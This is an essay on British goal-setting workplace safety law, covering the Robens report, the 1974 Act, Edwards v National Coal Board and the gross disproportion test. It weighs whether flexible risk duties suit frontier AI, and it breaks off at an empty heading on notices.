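# Robens-style goal-setting regulation and the case for flexible risk duties on new technology

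## General duties, fixed rules and "reasonably practicable"

Goal-setting law requires a result and lets the person it binds choose how to achieve it. A prescriptive rule instead requires a particular measure, such as a guard, a distance or a limit. Britain has regulated workplace safety mainly through goal-setting law since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which Parliament passed two years after a committee under Lord Robens recommended the change. Supporters cite the Act as evidence that goal-setting law can govern technology nobody foresaw, an argument now also made in debates about artificial intelligence. Assessing that argument requires a few legal terms and one court case, about a death in a coal mine in the late 1940s.

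### Two ways to prevent a fall

British law on falls from height contains both fixed rules and general duties. *The Work at Height Regulations 2005* require the top guard-rail on a construction job to stand at least 950 millimetres above the edge from which someone could fall, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The same regulations also require every employer, in construction or not, to do what is reasonably practicable to stop people working at height from falling far enough to injure themselves. This duty doesn't specify a rail, a net or a harness, so the employer has to decide which of them the job needs and is responsible for that decision.

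A general duty covers all risks from an activity, whether or not a specific rule mentions them, while a duty about falls covers only one hazard. The main duties of the 1974 Act are general duties. A duty holder is the person or organisation on whom the law places a duty.

Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government's business department, distinguishes the two approaches by who decides what the law requires, and when. The drafter of a prescriptive rule decides in advance, assuming that people who follow the rule will also serve its purpose. Under a goal, the duty holder decides when acting, and the regulator then has to judge whether the action met the goal. Whoever decides is also responsible for mistakes, so if a height turns out to be too low for some new kind of platform, the drafter is at fault if the rule fixed it, and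 the employer is at fault if the employer chose it. Decker credits goals with leaving room for new methods and adapting as an industry changes. He also reports that in some sectors smaller firms, unsure what is enough, have done too much or too little, and that a market for compliance consultants has developed around them.

Decker observes that pure examples of either approach are rare, and the rules on guard-rails mix the two. *Proposals for work at height* describes the planned rules as "goal-setting Regulations" with room for technical innovation, yet the finished regulations contain the 950-millimetre figure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, may exempt a firm from that figure if satisfied that nobody's safety will suffer. Outside construction, the regulations give no height and require only that barriers have sufficient dimensions. HSE's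 *Work at Height*, an online guide for employers, still suggests a minimum of 950 millimetres there and says that an employer who goes lower should justify it with a risk assessment. The Building Regulations and a European standard for access to machinery both give 1,100 millimetres for the places they cover.

So an employer under the flexible duty usually ends up with a specific guard-rail height too, but may depart from it by showing that something else works. Some guidance carries formal legal weight, and a duty holder who departs from an approved code of practice must show that they met the law in another way. All of this assumes that somebody has already worked out a sensible height, as somebody had for guard-rails.

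### Edwards v National Coal Board

The words "so far as is reasonably practicable" determine how much a duty requires. Where a statute says "shall" without qualification, the duty is absolute, and HSE explains that a defendant cannot plead that compliance was difficult or even impossible. The courts came to read "so far as practicable" as requiring every feasible precaution, whatever the cost. Adding "reasonably" makes cost relevant. The leading case on how to take cost into account is the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in Edwards v National Coal Board.

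Joseph Edwards, a timberman who propped up the roof and sides of the mine at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind with what surrounds it. The slant was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection could have detected it. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and excused them only if they could show that this was not reasonably practicable.

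*The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* (Gilles, 2002) sets out both sides' arguments. The claimant argued that timber should have supported the whole road, as it already did part of it, and that evidence of the expense was inadmissible. The Board, which had taken over the country's coal mines less than a year before the accident, answered that nothing had marked this stretch as dangerous. It argued that guarding against undetectable defects would mean propping every road in every mine, which was an impossible burden. The trial judge accepted this, but all three judges in the Court of Appeal found against the Board, although none of them ruled out considering cost.

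HSE still quotes Lord Justice Asquith's definition of "reasonably practicable". Before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The law excuses an owner who can show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

The Board lost because it offered no adequate evidence of what timbering would cost, for this road or for its mines as a whole, or of how much risk the timber would remove. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal-advice organisation CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered the question, although more than half the existing roads already had artificial support. Lord Justice Singleton pointed out that the owners had secured about half the length of this road, and he saw no reason why they could not have secured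 the rest. Lord Justice Tucker said the Board might have had a defence if it had planned to make every road safe, starting with the most urgent areas, and had not yet reached this pit, but it had produced no such plan.

Duty holders bear the burden of proof, and a firm that has never compared a risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it will struggle to prove what the comparison would have shown. In effect, the duty obliges duty holders to look for the dangers in their own activities before anyone is hurt, which is much of its appeal for technologies that inspectors do not yet understand.

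Gilles shows that the judgments left a good deal open. Asquith thought the relevant cost was that of timbering all the Board's travelling roads. Singleton looked at one road, four hundred yards long. Tucker would have started with the road and then considered the owner's obligations as a whole. The choice matters because a precaution that is cheap on one road may be ruinous across an industry. The judges also disagreed about how far the cost must outweigh the risk. They were following Lord Atkin's reasoning in a 1938 case about an unguarded machine, where he asked only whether the trouble of protecting it was disproportionate. Asquith added the requirement that the disproportion be *gross*, while Tucker said only that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

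### How much is gross?

HSE adopted Asquith's version. Its guide *ALARP "at a glance"*, written mainly for new HSE staff, starts from the presumption that the duty holder will adopt a safeguard. The law can require a measure that costs more than it is worth, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's illustration, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would plainly be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

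There is no formula for the cases in between. The larger the initial risk, the higher the ratio of cost to benefit a duty holder must accept. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a now-withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous sites, suggested a ratio of at least one or two for small risks and at least ten for risks on the edge of the intolerable.

The test has two abbreviations, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") and SFAIRP ("so far as is reasonably practicable"). HSE treats them as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting.

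The courts have been less committed to the word "gross" than HSE has. In Marshall v Gotham (1954), which concerned another mine roof and another undetectable flaw, the House of Lords excused the owner. Lord Reid considered that the danger was very rare, and that propping would have been troublesome, given far from complete protection and perhaps created a false sense of security among miners. Lord Keith doubted whether the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle such a case by itself. In the UK Supreme Court, in Baker v Quantum Clothing Group (2011), Lord Mance called a requirement of "substantial disproportion" an unjustified gloss on the statute. His remark did not decide the case, and Lord Dyson accepted in the same judgment that Edwards was the classic account of the test. HSE still applies gross disproportion, but a duty holder would have some grounds to contest it in court.

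### Judging a risk that is new

Usually nobody weighs risk against sacrifice from scratch. HSE's inspectors instead compare a firm's precautions with "good practice", meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law after discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A new technology may have no such standards. The guidance then is to follow existing good practice as far as it applies, ask what more could reduce the risk, and then compare risk with sacrifice directly from first principles.

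That comparison needs some estimate of the risk, which is hard to make when the technology is poorly understood. In its withdrawn note, HSE told inspectors to expect firms to be cautious and adopt any measure that looked reasonable on its face where uncertainty was large or the worst case could harm many people. This helps in deciding whether to act, but it helps less where nobody knows which measures work.

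Courts judge an employer by what people knew at the time, and Baker shows how this can apply to a risk that scientists are still uncovering. The claim concerned hearing loss among knitting workers exposed to noise between 85 and 90 decibels. An official code of 1972 had set the limit at 90, though it stated that lower levels still carried some risk. The Court of Appeal held that by early 1977 an ordinary employer could have worked out the danger from published tables, and should have provided ear protectors soon afterwards. A majority of the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that safety depends on the general knowledge and standards of the time and that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two companies were liable from 1985 because they had greater expertise.

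The statute in Baker was the Factories Act 1961, but it used the same qualifying words as the 1974 Act. On this reading, a flexible duty tightens as knowledge grows. For the ordinary firm, though, it tightened years after the research, partly because of an official number.

The history of noise regulation also offers an argument against legislating early in general terms. In a 1963 report that the Supreme Court later quoted at length, a committee under Sir Alan Wilson concluded that scientists did not yet know enough to support a law. It thought that any law passed then would be too general to enforce effectively, and that firms might treat minimum standards as sufficient even where the hazard was serious. The committee preferred voluntary action and more research.

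A general duty also lets the duty holder proceed without asking permission first. For some hazards, British law adds permissioning, under which an activity may start or continue only with the regulator's licence, consent or acceptance of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At nuclear sites, for example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can impose a hold-point, a stage that work may not pass without ONR's formal consent. Permissioning can leave the standard itself unchanged. In the regimes that HSE's note covered, the duty holder still had to demonstrate that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, but a regulator would examine the demonstration.

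### Why the question arises for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as developers release better ones, which is one reason lawmakers ask whether a general duty would suit them. A prescriptive rule has to name a measure, a test or a threshold, and developers may have changed their methods before it takes effect. A duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable would apply to each new model without amendment, and would leave developers to find the risks. Decker reports a common view that goal-setting law suits fast-moving and innovative sectors. He also reports the opposing view that fixed rules will always be needed as a backstop where conduct could cause widespread and catastrophic harm, as in a nuclear accident. Lawmakers who expect frontier AI to be both fast-moving and potentially catastrophic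 can find support for either approach.

Decker found little systematic research comparing goal-based regulation with fixed rules, so general evidence will not settle the choice between them. Critics have blamed serious failures on each. An American presidential inquiry concluded that regulation before the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 had turned people into "rule-following automatons", while critics of New Zealand's goal-based building regulation hold it partly responsible for some 42,000 leaking homes. Britain has applied general duties for half a century, including to technologies that were new at the time. The question is whether that record supports flexible duties for a technology that is new, fast-moving and poorly understood.

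## The Robens report's argument against detailed rules

The modern British case for general duties comes from a committee of inquiry that Barbara Castle, the Labour employment minister, appointed in May 1970. In its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), the committee argued that Britain had too much safety law of the wrong kind, and that Parliament should replace most of it with broad duties on the people who create risks.

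### The inquiry and its chairman

Reported accidents in factories had risen steeply since 1959. In 1964 employers reported 268,648, almost a third more than the year before and the most since the Second World War. Better reporting probably explains part of the rise, since government surveys in the early 1960s had found that employers failed to report about 40% of the accidents they should have. Factory deaths had fallen over the longer run, from an average of 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But the committee found no clear trend within the 1960s and feared that progress had levelled off, with about 1,000 people still dying at work each year.

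Castle's department had been trying since 1967 to revise the Factories Act, the main statute for manufacturing, but could not get unions and employers to agree. The historian Christopher Sirrs, in *Accidents and Apathy* (2015), describes the committee as largely a way to break the deadlock. Lord Robens chaired it, and the other six members were an industrialist, a trade unionist, a Conservative MP, a management consultant, a radiologist and a law professor. The committee received evidence from 183 organisations and individuals and visited Sweden, West Germany, Canada and the United States.

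Robens was a former Labour MP and Minister of Labour who chaired the National Coal Board, which had lost the Edwards case. In 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people, most of them children. *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022) recounts that Robens was slow to visit the site and wrongly blamed "natural unknown springs" beneath the tip, although the springs were common knowledge. The tribunal that investigated the disaster strongly criticised both Robens and the Board, which had taken a long time to admit liability. Iain McLean, a professor who later studied the official papers on Aberfan, called the choice of Robens to lead a safety inquiry "beyond satire". But Victor Feather, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), had suggested him, and Sirrs infers that Robens had kept his credibility with the unions.

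Robens had also made up his mind on some of the main questions. In *Human Engineering*, a book he published as the committee began work, he argued that safety law annoyed managers and fixed their attention on its minimum requirements. Sirrs found in the committee's archives that it took much of its thinking from the Department of Employment, which supplied its secretariat and early briefing papers. The committee accepted one such paper's list of defects in the existing system. It also accepted, without scrutiny, the Chief Inspector of Factories' belief that enforcement was bringing diminishing returns. By January 1971, seven months after its first meeting, it had decided that there should be a single new Act and that there were limits to what legislation could achieve. Agreement between the committee, the department and the inspectorate is therefore weaker support for the argument than agreement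 between three independent bodies would be, though none of this makes the argument wrong.

### The premises

The committee's reasoning rests on five premises:

1. Detailed rules cannot keep up with changing technology (the *argument from lag*).
2. Most accidents break no rule, so more rules, or stricter enforcement of existing ones, would prevent few of them.
3. A mass of detailed law encourages people to leave safety to the state, and the resulting apathy is the main cause of accidents.
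4. Those who create a risk know most about it and can best control it (the *argument from knowledge*).
5. A general duty binds a new technology from its first day and demands more as knowledge grows (the *argument from coverage*).

The committee concluded that one Act stating general duties should replace the existing statutes, that codes of practice should take the place of regulations wherever possible, and that industry should do more to regulate itself. The three named arguments are the ones that matter for new technology, while the other two premises concern whether and why the old law was failing.

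### The argument from lag

Nine groups of statutes governed safety at work in 1972, supported by nearly 500 sets of regulations and orders. Ministers had issued 107 of these under the Factories Act since 1960. The committee argued that neither Parliament nor the civil service could keep so much detail up to date. Regulations still in force covered the making of felt hats (1902), the cutting of files by hand (1903) and a lead process that nobody used any more (1921). Those for chemical works dated from 1922, long before petrochemical plants reached their modern scale. Meanwhile industry was rapidly adopting new chemicals and storing explosive and flammable materials in quantities that few people had imagined ten years earlier.

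New rules also took a long time to make. Under the Factories Act and the equivalent Act for offices and shops, the average gap between first draft and final regulation was five years, and one regulation took fifteen. The committee blamed this largely on procedure. Officials had to publish a draft and hold a public inquiry if it met a "general objection", so they consulted repeatedly to avoid one. Divided responsibility caused further delay. It was widely accepted that the controls on explosives and petroleum should extend to substances such as ammonium nitrate and liquefied petroleum gas, but officials from several departments had been discussing how to do this since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusion.

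These delays are weaker evidence for the argument from lag than they seem, because the five years reflected one British procedure and the committee itself proposed a quicker one. Its better point was that a rule prescribing a method goes out of date when the method does, however quickly officials wrote the rule. It wanted regulations to state objectives and leave technical detail to documents that are easy to revise. The law on industrial air pollution already did this by requiring the "best practicable means" of preventing offensive emissions. The chief inspector published standards, and meeting them was presumed to satisfy the requirement.

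The committee saw the record on power presses as strong evidence, though not proof, that detailed regulations can work. Accidents at these machines often lead to amputations, and the number reported fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971, after new regulations in 1965. The committee wanted officials choosing between a regulation and a code to ask whether they could describe the problem and the remedy precisely, and whether either was likely to change. By that test, a detailed rule suits power presses but not a technology whose hazards and safeguards are both still changing, so the argument that rules lag behind technology is strongest for the newest technologies.

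### Accidents that broke no rule

The best-known statistic in the Robens report is that only one accident in six involved a breach of a specific regulation. The committee cautiously presented this as something it had been told, and applied it only to "common accidents". These have causes such as falls, lifting and hand tools, and made up about four-fifths of reported accidents. Ashton, however, applies the figure to all accidents reported under the Factories Act. Firmer evidence came from a survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966 and attributed only 50 of 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

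W. H. Thompson, a solicitor whom about 10,000 injured people consulted each year, told the committee that the real problem was that nobody enforced the Factories Act. Official figures partly support his view. In 1970 factory inspectors made 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. There were 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, according to a speech in *Safety and Health at Work*, Hansard's record of a House of Lords debate on the report in January 1973. The TUC wanted more inspectors and higher fines. It noted that convictions for breaches of the fire rules rose fivefold in 1969, after a factory fire in Glasgow killed 22 people, and argued that inspectors should prosecute such offences without waiting for a disaster.

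The committee replied that no inspectorate could police hundreds of thousands of workplaces, and that criminal courts deal with past events when prevention is needed. The Chief Inspector, John Plumbe, had warned that firms would stop asking inspectors for advice if inspectors took every breach to court. The accident figures are a stronger reply, because even perfect enforcement would not prevent accidents that involved no breach of the rules.

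That reply works for falls and lifting injuries but not for industrial disease. One of the committee's own examples supports Thompson, because the law existed and the inspectorate failed to use it. Inspectors visited a London asbestos firm many times between 1953 and 1968. They knew conditions were unsatisfactory and successfully prosecuted the firm in 1964, but apparently never asked a court to order improvements. Several employees later won substantial damages for asbestosis.

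### Apathy

The committee called apathy "the most important single reason for accidents at work". It reasoned that any one person experiences too few serious accidents to learn caution from them, and that a mass of official rules leads people to think of safety as the inspector's job.

Critics took this as blaming the injured. Patrick Kinnersly attacked the idea in *The Hazards of Work* (1973), and Sirrs groups his criticism with Anthony Woolf's "Robens Report—The Wrong Approach", published in the *Industrial Law Journal* the same year. Sirrs and Ashton both reply that the committee held managers at least as responsible as workers. It wrote that employers "must first look to their own attitudes", and it wanted one director in each firm to oversee safety.

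That answer addresses the charge of unfairness, but not whether detailed law causes apathy. The committee's evidence was mostly its own impression. It had often met people who thought of safety as a matter of outside rules, such as those who asked for more frequent inspections. But people might ask for more inspections because they have seen inspections work. Sirrs also found the idea in the secretariat's November 1970 note summarising evidence, which attributed it to the Factory Inspectorate in wording very close to the final report's. The claim that detailed law causes apathy is the least well supported of the five premises, but the case for general duties does not depend on it.

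### The argument from knowledge

The committee placed the main responsibility for preventing accidents on "those who create the risks and those who work with them". It observed that each industry has its own problems, and that government departments accepted they could not write effective regulations without experts from industry. Workers knew how people on the shop floor really behave. The committee also repeated the Aberfan tribunal's point that a local authority may be at a disadvantage against a large enterprise with more technical expertise. This is a reason to put the duty on the enterprise, but it also means that outsiders may find it hard to check whether the enterprise has done enough.

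Some firms did use their knowledge well. The committee visited one that audited its own safety and required clearance certificates for new equipment, and its accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. But Ashton notes that the committee found its models mostly among large organisations that managed significant hazards. Factories with fewer than 100 workers employed a third of the factory workforce and failed to report half of their accidents.

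An employer may also know about a risk and not want to pay to reduce it. The committee answered that employers and workers have "a greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters, and that safety left no legitimate room for bargaining. Kinnersly called this a dangerous myth. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin, whose *Rules and Government* (1995) Sirrs quotes, thought the search for consensus had given the committee "almost a starry-eyed" view of rules and enforcement.

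Events in the 1960s support the critics. The government had been urging firms to set up joint safety committees of managers and workers, but a 1964 survey found that the largest firms had fewer committees than in 1956. In 1966 the Ministry of Labour warned that it would seek powers to make firms set them up, and by 1969 the number of committees in factories had risen from 5,826 to 9,487. The Robens committee described this increase as voluntary, although it acknowledged that political initiatives and talk of legislation had preceded it. It accepted elsewhere that fear of giving competitors an advantage could hold firms back. It thought a code of practice on noise would not work fast enough without legislation behind it, because cost and competition were such strong obstacles.

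The committee did not rely wholly on goodwill. It proposed legal duties on employers to consult their workers and write down a safety policy, and it wanted companies to publish their accident figures in their annual reports. Parliament went further on consultation, and from 1977 recognised unions could appoint safety representatives, a requirement the committee had thought rather too rigid. Myers (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, a review by former HSE staff of what became of each recommendation, reports that the 1974 Act gave ministers the power to require publication of accident figures, that they never used it, and that Parliament repealed it in 1985. Firms' knowledge is a good reason to place the duty on them, but the experience of the 1960s suggests that they also need outside pressure before they act on what they know.

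### The argument from coverage

The old statutes applied to particular premises, processes and substances, and anything the drafters had left out was unregulated. The committee cited a Department of Employment estimate that about five million people worked in places no safety statute covered, including schools, hospitals and airports. The main Acts also protected employees but gave the public little protection. In one case, a factory inspector warned a laundry owner about a defective spin-dryer, and the owner moved it to a self-service launderette he also owned. The safety Acts did not apply there because the launderette had no employees, and the machine seriously injured two children.

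The boundaries between statutes also caused trouble. When a factory inspector visited Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were to demolish empty oil tanks, he could not tell whether the site came under the Factories Act or the construction regulations. When a tank exploded two weeks later, his superiors had still not settled the question. The committee complained that officials had to decide which law applied when they needed to decide which experts could best advise. It did not claim that the legal doubt had caused the explosion.

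A general duty removes most of these gaps and lets an inspector act on any danger, including one that no specific rule covers. Lord Avebury applied this argument to new technology when he opened the Lords debate recorded in Hansard. He said detailed rules had hindered "an immediate attack on new risks", and that the proposed framework would help Britain to escape them.

The claim that a general duty demands more as knowledge grows comes less from the committee. The committee expected standards to rise mainly because codes of practice are easier to revise than regulations and can go beyond the minimum. Standards can also rise through the test of reasonable practicability, but slowly, as the Baker case showed.

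The TUC objected that general duties would be hard to enforce. It told the committee that safety standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of such duties in magistrates' courts. Some lawyers thought a general duty pointless because it would merely repeat the common law, the judge-made law under which employers already owed their workers a duty of care. The committee replied to the lawyers that few managers or workers knew the common law.

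The Robens report proposed the improvement notice to address the problem of enforcement. An inspector could order an employer to fix a particular fault by a set date without first going to court, and the employer could appeal to a tribunal. Approved codes would count as evidence in the appeal. The notice turns a general duty into a specific instruction for one workplace, which meets much of the TUC's objection, provided the inspector knows what to order. Inspectors can usually rely on a code for an established hazard, but there may be no code for a new one, and the inspector may know less about it than the firm does. The committee conceded that its proposed duty to consult workers could not be enforced "in any strict sense" because inadequate consultation would be difficult to prove.

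Early in 1973 the TUC joined the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers, in urging the government to legislate on the report as soon as possible.

### What the committee kept under state control

Some opponents saw the report as a programme of deregulation. Neil Kinnock, then a Labour backbencher, summed up its philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety", although he later helped the resulting bill through Parliament. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte, whom Sirrs cites, argue that the report was a blueprint for the deregulation of the 1980s and 1990s. Criticism of the system that followed has continued, and Brodie (2025), in *Work and Health*, praises a book subtitled *50 Years of Regulatory Failure* for its account of "stark deficiencies" in Britain's current position.

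The recommendations do not fit this reading well. The committee wanted industry to handle more of its ordinary problems so that the state could concentrate on the serious ones, and it proposed tighter control of the most dangerous activities. It recommended powers to license premises and processes that used particularly hazardous materials, such as stores of highly explosive substances, and to set qualifications for jobs such as driving a crane. It opposed wider licensing, partly because of the cost and partly because firms might come to think that the licensing authority was primarily responsible for controlling the risk.

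Dangerous substances worried the committee most. It cited an explosion at Feyzin in France, where gas escaped from a storage sphere during routine sampling, drifted to a road and ignited, killing 15 people. In 1970, a fire at a London depot sent burning gas containers flying into nearby houses. Local planning controls could not prevent such events, because firms often did not need permission to introduce a more dangerous process. The committee therefore called for "a comprehensive regime of control from the centre" over the making, storage and use of intrinsically dangerous substances, with a special unit of expert inspectors to enforce it. The law on major hazards developed along these lines after 1974, but only following further disasters.

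For new chemicals, the committee wanted more than a general duty that would apply once they were in use. Ashton records that it proposed requiring manufacturers to ensure adequate safety testing before they sold a new substance for industrial use. Anyone marketing such a substance would also have to give the new safety authority basic information about it, which a standing advisory committee would consider. The argument from knowledge helps explain this requirement, because if the maker knows most about a new substance, the regulator can judge the risk only if the maker shares what it knows.

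The committee wanted prosecution to be rarer and reserved for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused serious injury or could have done so, with "considerably increased" maximum fines. It named no figure, but mentioned a bill in Jersey that would raise the basic maximum tenfold, from £100 to £1,000. An employer who ignored an improvement notice would face a fine for every day of delay, and an inspector would be able to stop work at once in an emergency.

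The committee's plan needed inspectors to advise firms as well as police them. The committee knew that inspectors would therefore have to do more, but it did not recommend how many there should be. Tombs and Whyte argue that self-regulation on the Robens model collapses if one party fails to do its part, as when budget cuts leave the regulator unable to enforce the law properly.

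## How the 1974 Act applies to a technology that has no rules of its own

A hypothetical factory begins to bond metal parts with a new resin. One company makes the resin, another designed the machine that heats it, and a vent releases the vapour above a public footpath. The vapour is flammable, and nobody has studied the effects of breathing it for years. No regulation mentions the process, and HSE has published nothing about it. Regulations on broad classes of hazard, such as flammable or harmful substances, cover parts of the process. The general duties in the 1974 Act cover all of it from the first shift. HSE holds that these duties also cover artificial intelligence used at work.

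### Duties on the first day

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the factory, as an employer, to ensure the health, safety and welfare of all its employees at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. The section lists examples of what this includes, such as safe machinery and systems of work, safe handling of substances, and training. The list does not limit the duty, which also covers dangers the list does not mention.

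Section 3 extends the duty to people the factory does not employ, including walkers on the footpath and workers sent by other firms. *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* (1994) concerned a contractor's employee who was badly burned in a flash fire while repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The Court of Appeal held that a risk to outsiders is enough to make the operator liable, unless the operator proves that it did everything reasonably practicable. Hiring another firm to run the resin machine would therefore not by itself free the factory from the duty. Section 3 does less to help the walkers find out about the risk, because it requires a firm to inform the public only in cases that regulations specify.

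The factory may know little about the resin's chemistry or the machine's inner workings. Section 6 of the 1974 Act therefore places duties on those who design, make, import or supply products for use at work. They must make the product safe so far as is reasonably practicable, test it, and tell customers how to use it safely. If a serious risk later comes to light, they must send customers revised information. The machine's designer and the manufacturers of the machine and the resin must also carry out "any necessary research" to discover risks and then, so far as is reasonably practicable, remove or reduce them. Reasonable practicability limits the duty to remove or reduce these risks, but not the duty to look for them, and the Act does not say how much research is necessary.

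This research duty is the Act's most direct way of dealing with unknown hazards, because it requires the companies best placed to find a danger to look for it. But a supplier is not responsible for a risk if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances in which it would arise. A company may also rely on someone else's research where that is reasonable. A designer or supplier can pass on some responsibility for a machine if the buyer promises in writing to take specified precautions.

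These three sections do not require anyone to tell HSE that the process exists. The Robens committee had wanted makers of new industrial substances to give the safety authority basic information about those substances. The 1974 Act allows ministers to make regulations requiring notification, but until they do, HSE may first hear of a new process from an inspection, a complaint or an accident.

### Why the general duties are qualified

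Without the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 2 would make an employer guilty whenever an employee faced a risk, even a small one that would be very expensive to remove. Parliament could not weigh the cost of each safeguard in 1974 because it did not know which hazards would arise, so it left that judgement to duty holders.

People who draft a regulation for a known hazard can do the weighing themselves and make the result an absolute requirement, as they did with the 950-millimetre guard-rail. Official policy is to base proposals for new regulations on what is reasonably practicable, but HSE notes that some regulations had to follow European directives with a different standard. Under section 15 of the 1974 Act, regulations can also modify or exclude the general duties for particular classes of case, and they can ban an activity or allow it only under licence. Ministers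 could therefore add fixed rules and permissioning to the general duties once they knew enough about a technology or were worried enough about it.

The European Commission challenged the qualification in Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05). A 1989 directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work. It let governments limit employers' responsibility for unforeseeable or exceptional events, but the Commission argued that the British qualification went further by excusing employers on grounds of cost. In 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the qualification breached the directive. The Court did not rule that the qualification was the best way to protect workers.

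### Assessing the risk

Employers must assess the risks of their work, and Aviva's *Health and Safety at Work*, an insurer's guide, notes that those with five or more employees must do so in writing. The factory can borrow good practice from similar work, such as extracting flammable vapour and guarding hot machinery. It can often use common sense to decide whether it must do more. HSE expects a firm to adopt a cheap measure that removes much of the risk, and accepts that the firm may reject a very expensive one that makes little difference. Cost-benefit analysis is for less obvious cases, which HSE says often involve high hazards or new technologies with potentially serious consequences.

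Suppose 20 people work near the resin machine, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a fire in any year. An automatic shutdown system would cut this to 1 in 100,000 for the 25 years it lasts. The number of deaths it would avert is:

20 workers × 25 years × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) = 0.045

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £90,000. The gross disproportion test multiplies this by a "disproportion factor". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft HSE checklist that an association of pipeline operators circulated, treats a measure as not worth doing if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the factor. With a factor of 3, the factory must spend up to £270,000.

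Both the factor and the value of a death are open to argument. The 3 comes from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in 1987. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. It still quotes these figures as rules of thumb in its principles for cost-benefit analysis, but adds that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a disproportion gross.

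The £2 million is a round figure for illustration. HSE's principles give no value for preventing a death, and its withdrawn note for inspectors of hazardous sites used about £1 million. The principles explain how to treat future benefits. The Treasury discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, but HSE assumes that the value of preventing a death grows by about 2% a year as people become richer, so the effective discount rate is 1.5%.

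| Change to the calculation | Most the factory must spend |
|---|---|
| None | £270,000 |
| £1 million a death instead of £2 million | £135,000 |
| Benefits discounted at 1.5% a year | about £225,000 |
| Both risks ten times lower than estimated | £27,000 |
| Both risks ten times higher than estimated | £2.7 million |

The last two rows matter most for a new technology. HSE warned in its withdrawn note that estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it was writing about established industries. If the shutdown system costs £200,000, the factory must install it under the central estimate, but under the lowest estimate the cost is more than seven times the ceiling. The real range is probably wider, because a higher risk also justifies a higher factor. The range also depends on both estimates being wrong in the same direction. If they can be wrong independently,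 the factory cannot be sure that the system reduces the risk at all.

In such cases HSE relies more on judgement than on the calculation. It expects a firm to vary its assumptions and show whether the answer changes, particularly if the firm wants to prove that it need do no more. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument, or as a reason to depart from established good practice. Under the cautious approach in the withdrawn note, the factory would probably have to install the shutdown system. The factory may not know whether extraction is enough to deal with the long-term effects of the vapour.

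### How good practice develops

If other factories adopt the resin, they will share what they learn. The manufacturer will improve its instructions, a trade association may publish advice, and HSE may issue guidance. HSE's *Innovation in regulation* (2017) gives hydrogen-powered vehicles as an example. Companies, academics and HSE spent about a decade working out codes and standards for the vehicles and their refuelling stations, and a wind-powered station opened in Sheffield in 2015 while that work continued. The same document describes plans to bring robots from factories into farming. HSE wrote that the effects on safety were uncertain and that research would put it in a better position to advise. The general duties already applied to any farmer who bought such a robot, but HSE did not yet know enough to tell the farmer how to comply.

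Some guidance eventually becomes an approved code of practice, which gives the general duty specific content for a particular hazard. Under section 16 of the 1974 Act, HSE can approve a code that it or someone else has written, after consultation and with a minister's consent. It can revise the code through the same steps, without amending the law. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but it counts against a firm that cannot show that it complied with the law in another way.

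A firm that follows up-to-date good practice designed for its situation usually doesn't have to compare risk and cost itself, because the people who developed the practice have already done so. The firm remains legally responsible for the result and must keep its precautions under review, since new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. HSE tells its staff to press for stronger controls where there is sound evidence that a hazard is much worse than people thought. It accepts weaker controls if the hazard turns out to be much less serious, and it accepts that a firm may not have to bring old equipment up to the standard of new equipment.

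HSE does not treat the best current practice as the legal minimum. If a few firms adopt stricter controls than the rest, inspectors should not enforce those controls elsewhere until HSE has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. A firm may also drop its own stricter standard and return to the accepted one. This protects firms from having to match every improvement a rival makes. It also delays the regulation of a new technology, because the first good safeguards will often be voluntary measures at a few leading firms, and HSE has to judge them before it can require them of everyone. The argument from coverage is right that a general duty can require more as knowledge grows, but only after someone has turned that knowledge into a standard.

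### Notices

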